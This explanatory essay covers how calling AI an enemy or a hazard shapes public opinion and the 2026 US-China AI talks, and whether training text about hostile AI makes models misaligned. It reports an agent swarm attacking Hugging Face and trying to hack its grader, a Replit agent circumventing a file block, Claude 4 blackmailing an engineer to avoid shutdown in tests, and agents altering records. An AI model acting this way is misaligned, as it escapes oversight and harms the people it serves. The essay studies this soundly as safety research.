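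Seeing humans and AI as competitors seems to make people avoid AI. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies in which people who believed that AI can gain only at humans' expense were more averse to it, because it seemed to threaten what makes humans special. They responded by denying that AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. Denying AI's competence is a poor way to prepare for any danger it poses. If a public that comes to see AI as an enemy responds in the same way, it might be less alarmed than campaigners expect.

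However, the aversion was weaker when the task was dangerous, presumably because people would rather send a machine than go themselves. Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026), in *The impact of anthropomorphism on perceived warmth-competence of AI and human-AI cooperation*, found that describing AI in human terms made it seem warmer and more competent. This made people more willing to cooperate with it, even when they read that it threatened human interests. But pictures of more human-looking robots made people less willing to cooperate, and this effect depended on how much they felt robots threatened human uniqueness.

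These findings may partly reflect the stories people already know. *A moral Turing test* suggests that stories of AI as a Pandora's box, full of threats to replace humans, encourage an "us vs. them" attitude. This is an interpretation of how people reacted to moral judgements written by AI, and the study did not show them such stories. Giving people different stories first would be an easy way to test the idea.

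### Enemy, accident or misconduct

A politician who wants tighter rules on AI can blame the same danger on a hostile machine, a technical accident or a reckless company. To compare these descriptions fairly, an experiment would have to hold everything else constant. Researchers could tell every participant that a model had broken into government computers, with the same damage and evidence in each version. Some would read that the AI had turned against people, others that its containment had failed, and others that the company had skipped safety checks to save money. The researchers could then ask how strongly participants supported domestic regulation, a treaty with a rival country and punishing the company.

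The research described here lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of calling AI an enemy. The closest large test, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, examined which dangers people worry about. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, people remained more worried about the immediate harms.

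This is evidence against James O'Sullivan's claim that warnings about superintelligence distract people from the harm companies do today, at least as far as public concern goes. It does not answer the whole objection, because governments have limited time for legislation even if voters can worry about both. The headlines also varied the kind of danger, not whether they presented AI as an enemy or a hazard.

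*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) links the use of "we" rather than "I" to a greater sense of threat from AI. Appeals to a common humanity can hardly avoid the word "we", so they may make AI seem more dangerous even when they do not call it an enemy. An experiment on the enemy frame would therefore need to use the same pronouns in every version. It would also need to make the danger sound equally serious in each. Otherwise, people may support regulation because war language sounds more urgent, as it did for climate change, and not because they see an enemy.

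Support for regulation could also move in a different direction from support for a treaty. A voter could want strict rules for all AI companies and still refuse any agreement that depended on trusting China. Veitch and colleagues gave a talk called "Perceived Intergroup Competition Shapes Public Consent for Deregulating Artificial Intelligence" at a conference on the social psychology of AI in June 2026, listed in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026). If the competition is with another country, this would fit the concern that the rival-state frame makes citizens accept fewer safeguards.

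A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to finish on 1 November 2026, may show whether people's priorities depend on which identity they have in mind. Participants say what they expect AI to do, then reflect on an identity, such as their economic one. They divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI, and say how much they support policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Researchers could use the same method to ask people to think of themselves as Americans, as Chinese or as humans before they choose between a national and an international AI programme.

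It would also be worth measuring whom people blame. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* (2025), a review, reports that people tend to blame an AI system that causes harm more than they would blame a human, and can use AI as a scapegoat for their own bad behaviour. Describing AI as an enemy might strengthen this tendency and leave people less angry with the company that built it. It might just as easily make them furious that anyone built it. Campaigners who want companies held legally liable have good reason to find out which reaction is more common before they describe AI this way.

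## What the United States and China did as AI came to be called a shared danger

American and Chinese officials held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, then none for over two years. In 2026, while warnings about AI grew much louder, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it at three meetings, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. These meetings give some idea of how governments respond to such warnings, which experiments on students and online volunteers cannot show. The differences between the two governments' published accounts of the meetings are part of the evidence.

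### Beijing in May

On 7 May a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a Wall Street Journal story that the two governments might start official talks on AI at the coming summit. The ministry said it had "no information available". But Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* pointed out that AI safety had not been so clearly on the two countries' public agenda since Geneva.

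Mythos, a new Anthropic model, exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks hurried to repair their systems. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, reports that the model alarmed both governments enough for officials to discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel. In 2024, Chinese delegates had dismissed runaway AI as an academic matter. One person who had urged Trump's team to continue the Geneva dialogue said the team had not cared much either, but "that's all changed in the past few weeks".

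Officials were mainly worried about who might get hold of such models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argued that people could misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. White House officials also wanted a channel to avoid conflicts over the use of these systems, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. China suggested that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, lead the talks, although neither the Treasury nor the finance ministry specialises in AI.

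In an interview during the summit, Bessent described a plan for a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other "non-state" groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead, and said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. He said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". Lawder also reports that Washington had just cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

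The American and Chinese official accounts barely overlap. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, covers Iran, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft and imports of American poultry, but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo describes AI as something for the two "leading AI powers" to develop and govern together, and does not mention any specific danger.

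Members of Congress disagreed about the plan, though not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican senator quoted by Semafor, supported talks because he expected the Chinese to face threats to their culture just as Americans would. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, expected China to use the talks to steal intellectual property. Specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

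The United States and China made slow progress toward an official dialogue on AI. On 3 September Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that they had gone so long without one while incidents involving advanced systems multiplied. IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier Trump had told business leaders at the White House that America was "way ahead of number two", meaning China.

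### The September alarm

By then investigators were studying the attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. His announcement had 172 million views on X when it was reproduced nine days later in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

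Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay on 12 September. He wanted to slow AI development because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm as badly behaved as the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective", a phrase that would suit an enemy army, but he proposed remedies that would suit a hazard. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

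ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press article, quotes Amodei as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, in part by continuing to restrict its purchases of advanced chips, because he worried that Chinese companies might otherwise pull ahead while American ones held back.

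The race game described earlier shows why someone might want both. In its invented numbers, a state that holds back while its rival races gets −0.5, and would get 0 by racing too. Suppose chip restrictions slow the rival so much that holding back alone is worth 0.5 instead. The United States could then safely hold back whatever China did. However, China might take the restrictions as proof that the United States was already racing, and a state that expects a race does better by joining it. This is another security dilemma, because the measure that makes restraint safer for one side gives the other side less reason to believe in that restraint.

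Beijing reacted badly to the essay. On 14 September the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The complaint fits Dong Ting's argument that countries compete to define the danger, but it was at least as much about chips as about the warning. The next day Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

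American companies responded to the warnings more readily than their government did. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Trump argued that regulation could let China overtake America. On the same day as Beijing's complaint, he wrote, "We are leading China, and all others."

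Each side also thought the other had agreed to talk out of weakness. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to talk because America was ahead. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were arguing that Washington wanted to talk because China was gaining the upper hand. In both explanations, discussing a shared danger is part of the AI race.

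### Washington in September

Xi arrived on 23 September, the day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he told Trump that the two countries could compete in AI but could "cooperate even more", and that they should jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse" and keep it under human control. Misuse involves people with bad intentions, but "human control" is vaguer, since people can lose control of a machine by accident or because it acts to escape their control.

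The leaders agreed on a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November, and a "communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). These appear seventh on the list. The fourth item does appeal to a common enemy, but it refers to the Second World War, when the two countries were allies and "fought side by side", rather than to AI.

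The American text described the same agreement in different words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, as quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's list calls it AI throughout. People who warn of extinction use "superintelligence" for a future system, but Trump uses it for the whole technology, seemingly as a compliment. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on a website whose menu of priorities begins with "Lead the World in AI".

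Neither government explained what would count as an incident, or what it would have to tell the other. The word "incident" was useful to negotiators because two governments can agree to report one without first agreeing whether to blame the machine, its maker or a criminal. But it also lets each of them decide that an embarrassing failure was not an incident.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the Trump-Xi summit, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more doubtful in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also praised AI's value in global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". China's foreign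 minister, Wang Yi, described the result as an agreement to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

### Shenzhen in November

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions extended to chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They might slow AI development in China but not elsewhere, and China did not agree to them.

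In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements.

The scope of this understanding is uncertain. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the others. Like US-Soviet arms control, the understanding addresses the two rivals' fear of what their armies might do to each other.

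In May, Bessent had described AI as something both countries should keep from criminals. He later insisted that competition would not affect the understanding, but also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" for chips. He also applauded the White House for setting up the incident channel.

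### Whether the language made a difference

| Meeting | How the American side described AI | How the Chinese side described AI | What the two governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | A tool for criminals and a race America was winning | A technology to develop and govern together | Agreed to hold talks |
| **Washington, September** | "Super intelligence", with risks and benefits, and a race | A technology open to misuse, which must stay under human control | Agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents |
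| **Shenzhen, November** | An innovation that rules could hamper, a race, and a weapon that needs human decisions | A technology that must stay under human control | Reached an understanding on military decisions, by Bessent's account, while Washington restricted access to chips |

None of these descriptions presents AI as an opponent with its own aims. "Human control" comes closest, but the phrase could equally apply to a nuclear reactor, which has no aims. If the common adversary frame helped produce the agreements, it must have done so indirectly, for instance by worrying voters or advisers. The year's events are better evidence about the language of shared danger in general, which also covers hazards and criminals.

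Such language came before the agreements. Friedman had twice called for the United States and China to cooperate on AI before the Beijing summit, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* counted him among "a growing chorus". But people had been giving similar warnings for years. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed to the talks that took place in Geneva. Those talks then lapsed, although the warnings continued. Officials showed renewed interest only after Mythos appeared, and they did so within weeks. The timing suggests that they responded more to the model's ability to break into banks than to further warnings.

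Officials were already discussing an emergency channel in early May, four months before Coxon resigned and Amodei wrote his essay, so neither man can have given them the idea. The alarm in September may have hurried them along. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, when public concern was at its height. The news that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers came later, while Xi was already in Washington.

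However, American officials could have treated Mythos simply as an advantage over China. Anthropic did refuse a Chinese think tank access to it, according to Semafor. To see the model as a reason for talks, officials had to believe that both countries were vulnerable and that neither could deal with the problem alone. Years of warnings may have prepared them to think so. Public statements do not reveal what changed an official's mind, but historians might be able to tell from private memoranda, as they can for Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva.

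Another possible explanation is that better relations in general led to the talks on AI, as Russia Matters thought they would have to. Trump and Xi were also reaching agreements on tariffs, aircraft and drug enforcement. Each was hosting an international summit that he wanted the other to attend, and a dialogue on AI was easy to announce. On this account, the shared danger mostly affected what the talks were about. The improvement in relations and the alarm about AI came in the same year, so their effects are hard to separate.

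Talk of winning continued as talk of danger grew. Trump told reporters in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." R. David Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) in June, thought that people on both sides used the idea of a race to advance other objectives. If so, starting to discuss safety gave them no reason to drop it. The two kinds of talk sometimes reinforced each other, as when Bessent said China would listen because America was ahead.

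The agreements did not require either country to train models more slowly, admit inspectors or give up chips. In the terms of the race game, the two countries did not choose restraint, though they may have begun to build the confidence that restraint would need. A channel for incidents could also stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway model for a deliberate attack. Such a channel would be useful even to governments determined to race, which may be why the two countries could agree to it.

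Even one year of relations between the United States and China can count against sweeping claims about shared threats and rivalry. Reagan imagined that differences would quickly vanish under an alien threat. In 2026 many prominent people described AI as a threat of that size, yet Washington placed new restrictions on China three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The race also did not prevent all cooperation. Beijing's anger at Amodei did not stop it from making an agreement with Washington eleven days later.

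It is impossible to tell from that year alone what would have happened without the warnings, because no other pair of rival powers faced the same models and incidents without them. The nearest comparison is with the same two countries in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so before Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that some agreements of this kind need no recent scare. But the United States had a different president then and AI was less capable, so the comparison is weak. It is also unclear whether calling AI an enemy would have achieved more than calling it a risk, because neither president called it an enemy.

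Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The incident channel may eventually provide better evidence than the summits of whether the two governments take the shared danger seriously. A government that reported through it the escape of a model built in its own country would embarrass its own companies, and perhaps reveal how advanced they were, to protect a rival. It would have little reason to do that unless it took the danger seriously.

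## Whether text about hostile AI makes models hostile

Warnings about hostile AI could help make AI hostile if language models learn from them how AI systems behave. The prophecy would fulfill itself through imitation, without the AI having to fear an attack or calculate its chances in a war.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this worry in a March 2025 essay, which Tice and colleagues credit for the term "self-fulfilling misalignment". Turner still calls the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

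### How a model could learn the part

A model learns what robots in stories tend to do because it has to predict the next words of those stories in pretraining. For example, the robot often fights back when an engineer reaches for the off switch. The training text also includes research papers on how AI might deceive people, news about misbehaving chatbots and arguments about extinction. The model forms a general picture of AI systems from all of this text, just as it does for other kinds of characters and people.

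After pretraining, a model can continue a text in almost any voice. Post-training then teaches it to play mainly one character, a helpful AI assistant. Developers often put an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant" before a conversation. Whatever the model has learned about AI in general may affect this character. This can happen even if the model has never seen examples of the character misbehaving, because models can learn a statement in training and later act on it in a quite different setting.

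Post-training can't cover every situation. Suppose a model has practised on thousands of chats about recipes and tax returns. A company then lets it manage the office email, where it finds a message saying that someone plans to delete the model. None of the practice chats looks like this, but many stories do, so the model may act as the AI in those stories usually does.

Each of these steps is plausible, but a model that behaves like a science fiction villain may not have learned to do so from science fiction. It may resist being switched off because it has a task to finish, and it could have learned about blackmail from crime novels with no AI in them. To find out whether text about AI causes the behavior, researchers have to change that text and keep everything else the same.

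### Changing what models learn about AI

Tice and colleagues did this by training several models from scratch, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Both numbers are small compared with those for leading models.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed as much text about AI as they could. They dropped every document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". They replaced the removed documents, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, with repeats of other documents. The filter caught much more than stories about evil machines. It flagged a news article about a public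 discussion of the ethics of military AI. It also flagged a podcast transcript that was partly an advertisement for a free networking course, though a guest also predicted "genocidal conflict" between humans and any equally intelligent species.

Other models learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AI. The negative documents described AI systems that deceived people, sought power or protected themselves when the stakes were high. The positive documents showed AI systems in similar situations behaving as their developers intended, often after considering the alternative. Both kinds included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries. The invented documents usually made up about 1 percent of the training text.

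The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one, the model is designing its successor, and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values while fooling the evaluators. A model's misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which it chooses the misaligned answer. To check that the answers were clear, the researchers also tested GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose.

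The invented documents matched 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models had learned anything more general.

| Text about AI in training | Score on matched questions (%) | Score on textbook questions (%) | Score on matched questions after post-training (%) |
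|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Negative documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Negative documents only at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Positive documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Positive documents only at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Positive documents had the largest effect, reducing the score from 45 to 9 percent on the matched questions and from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions. The models had therefore learned more than a list of answers, although both sets of questions had the same format and came from the same question-writing model.

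The evidence that negative text does harm is weaker. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text was close to chance, and adding negative documents throughout training only brought the score to 51. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely of all to pick whichever answer came first. Because the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, this habit pulls a score towards 50. Part of the gap between ordinary and filtered text may therefore reflect confusion about the questions rather than a preference for misbehaving. Only the models that received negative documents late in training clearly preferred the misaligned answers, and people who publish essays online cannot control when in training their text is used.

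### What remained after further training

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training: more than two million example conversations, then about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. For the scores in the table's last column, they told each model to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The model with positive documents throughout still scored 25 percentage points better than the one trained on ordinary text.

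After post-training, the model with negative documents throughout scored 21 percent, unexpectedly better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, text about misbehaving AI could even make a model safer. But adding about a tenth as many negative documents, only at the end, left the final model worse, at 43 percent. The researchers do not have a clear explanation for these differences. They could afford only one training run for each mixture of text, so they could not tell how much the results would vary by chance.

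The researchers then trained the models on almost 1.9 million more conversations unrelated to safety, mainly multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The scores barely changed, although harmless training of this kind can weaken safeguards and earlier research had suggested that models tend to revert to habits from pretraining.

However, when the researchers trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all four main models began to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. One that had earlier been trained on positive documents about AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Such documents evidently give a model little protection against later harmful training.

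The positive documents also reduced ability, lowering the average score on seven standard tests from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent. Scores fell most on two tests of basic reasoning, by 11 percentage points when the positive documents appeared throughout training but by only 2 or 3 points when they came at the end.

All of this evidence comes from small models answering a multiple-choice test. The models could not carry out a long deception or run a computer network, so the experiment does not show what they would do if they could. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with much larger models. In the closest work on larger systems, researchers trained a model on additional documents after its main pretraining instead of changing the pretraining itself.

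### The reply that post-training matters more

The example about designing a successor comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems increasingly take over the work of building AI. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, responds in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* to the complaint that writing such scenarios could help bring them about. It mainly argues that pretraining has much less influence on a model's values than post-training.

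The group's main example was Claude 4, Anthropic's model at the time. It must have learned from plenty of text about killer robots, but it mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its developers wanted rather than like the Terminator. It also seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which few writers on the internet do. Its flaws, such as flattery, looked like behavior that post-training had accidentally rewarded.

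The group expects another kind of post-training to become more important. Developers increasingly train models to solve difficult programming and math problems by rewarding whatever works, which could teach a model to treat every rule as an obstacle. The AI Futures Project cites an agent at Replit, a software company, that edited a file it had been told not to edit. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a program to get around the block, then tried to persuade people to edit the file for it. This behavior can be explained without any influence from stories about robots. The OpenAI swarm that attacked Hugging Face may be a similar case, since it also tried to hack the program that was grading it.

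The AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 experiment in which Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude constantly cheats to get rewards. This made it more likely to cheat than a version trained on documents that said it never did, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the difference. The group concludes that such descriptions become self-fulfilling only if they are very prominent in training and there is little later correction.

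Tice and colleagues' results support only part of this reply. Post-training lowered the ordinary model's score by 11 percentage points, while positive documents lowered it by 36. However, the safety examples in their post-training mostly dealt with dangerous or toxic requests from users, not with AI that deceives its developers or seeks power, so better post-training might have lowered the score more. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size that had never seen their positive documents, scored 8 percent with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. This shows that a model can reach a low score without those documents, but it does not prove that post-training was the reason, because OLMo 2's pretraining was also different.

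The AI Futures Project's argument about the future is more speculative. The group cites an estimate that the share of computing power spent on training models to reason would rise from between 1 and 10 percent to 50 percent by 2026. It guesses that this training's influence on a model's values would rise too, but admits that it knows of no formal argument for this. But a small amount of training can also have a large effect, as did the documents that Tice and colleagues added at the end.

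One reader objected that the group had ignored situations post-training does not cover, where a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining. In the reader's example, a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions is acting like Iago, the flatterer who ruins Othello. Anthropic researchers later reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4's worst behaviour.

### Why Claude 4 chose blackmail

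In a test like the one Max Tegmark described to Sanders's panel, Claude 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour in safety training, it might have done so in training for other abilities, or the safety training might have had a gap that left Claude to fall back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining.

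Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved largely because of a gap between its safety training and the test. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, but the test put Claude in charge of an email account and let it act without a user. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI character to behave. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the safety training had improved a character called Claude more than it had improved AI characters in general.

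The researchers then tried to change what the model expected of AI characters. They generated stories in which an AI followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training an experimental model on these stories and on documents about the constitution reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

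Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its low expectations of AI from science fiction. Their experiments do not establish this, because they added stories about well-behaved AI without removing any about hostile AI. The added stories might have reduced the blackmail whatever had caused it. An AI company would benefit from blaming fiction, though the researchers mostly blame a gap in Anthropic's own training.

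Their most efficient remedy was in post-training, which supports the AI Futures Project's position. They first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They then trained Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. This brought the rate almost to zero with only 3 million tokens. Examples that resembled the test had needed about 28 times as many tokens for the same improvement.

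Pretraining and post-training can compete, but what a model has already learned about itself can also change what it learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical post-training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values.

The blackmail results were also given too much credit. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test, and that the new training data showed fictional AIs making different choices in the same kinds of difficult situations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, however, the stories did not target those situations, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained directly on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar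 situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

Anthropic has since found other kinds of misconduct in simulated workplaces, where AI agents altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript. Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work on understanding what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey had found that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This makes gaps in post-training likely, so what a model learned in pretraining may still matter. The remedy of training models on stories of good AI may also generalize poorly, because it too is an attempt to shape character.

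### Stories, analysis and calls to arms

Negative text about AI varies in how much it describes AI behavior, though people who worry about self-fulfilling misalignment often speak of it as if it were all alike. A film in which robots kill people and a paper explaining why an AI might deceive its developers are different kinds of text, but both describe how an AI behaves. A column calling on humanity to unite against AI may describe very little of that behavior. Friedman's column on the common foe, for example, mostly describes what criminals could do with AI.

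| What researchers changed | Stories of AI doing harm | Analysis of why it might | Calls to treat AI as an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Tice and colleagues | Removed | Removed | Probably removed, along with much neutral text |
| Negative documents by Tice and colleagues | Added | Added | Not tested separately |
| False reports about Claude by Hu and colleagues | Added, about cheating only | Not tested separately | Not tested |
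| Stories and documents by Kutasov and colleagues | Kept, with good stories added | Kept, with documents on good conduct added | Not tested |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of calling AI an enemy. The filter came closest to removing text that does this, but it removed so much other text that any of it could have caused the effect. Each negative document combined a story about an AI choosing a harmful action with an analysis of why it had avoided the better one, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the stories and the analysis either.

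Thousands of articles calling on humanity to defeat AI might teach a model something different from stories about dangerous robots. The model could learn from either that AI systems are dangerous. It could also learn from the articles that people are hostile to AI, which matters more for a system that plans ahead and predicts that it will be attacked. Or it might mainly learn how politicians and columnists write, with no effect on how it acts as an assistant. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on equal amounts of each kind of text, then measuring how the copies behave and how they predict people will treat them.

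Describing AI as a hazard instead of an enemy would change little if descriptions of AI deceiving people are what make models hostile. Even a calm accident report about a model that deceived its operators contains such a description.

Even detailed text about danger can help. The positive documents often described how an AI that could have seized power or escaped decided not to. Tice and colleagues think this may be why these documents worked so much better than the filter, which left a model with little information about how an AI should act when the stakes are high.

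### Changing the training data

AI companies can filter out text about hostile AI, label it, or outweigh it with positive documents. The simple filter that Tice and colleagues used also removes useful text, and they do not recommend it for commercial models. A more careful filter would cost more to build and run. Filtering also seems to add little once a model has been trained on positive documents. After post-training, the model with both filtering and positive documents scored 7 percent, compared with 9 percent for the model with positive documents alone.

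Companies may still have a good reason to filter some technical material. A model that learned in detail how developers monitor its reasoning might be better at hiding its plans. Removing such details affects much less text than removing every sad story about a robot.

Turner suggests conditional pretraining, in which training documents are labelled by the kind of behaviour they show and the finished model is asked for good behaviour. This would let a model learn about hostile AI without taking it as an example, so it would still know enough to help safety researchers. However, someone would have to label an enormous amount of text correctly, and a user might find a way to ask for bad behaviour. Turner also suggests gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain text to one part of the network that developers could later switch off. The experiments by Tice and Kutasov did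 not test either method on text about hostile AI.

Adding good examples has the best evidence. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of documents, which is very little for a company that trains large models. A company can also add them late in training, so it does not have to start from scratch.

The content of the examples matters, though. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) responded to Anthropic's findings by calling for a better "imagination diet" for machines. Tice and colleagues had tried something like this with more than 5,000 works of fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories improved a model's score much less than documents about AI in high-stakes situations did. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction, perhaps because their stories described the AI's reasons or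 because their models were larger. They are not sure whether the stories needed to show an AI with good mental health, as theirs did, or whether any AI that was kind and ethical would do.

A model may also learn to describe good behaviour better than it practises it. After training on the constitution, Claude gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. This suggests it had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character. Training on examples of good behaviour could therefore make a model look safer than it is, particularly if the examples resemble the tests.

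### Whether people should stop writing about the danger

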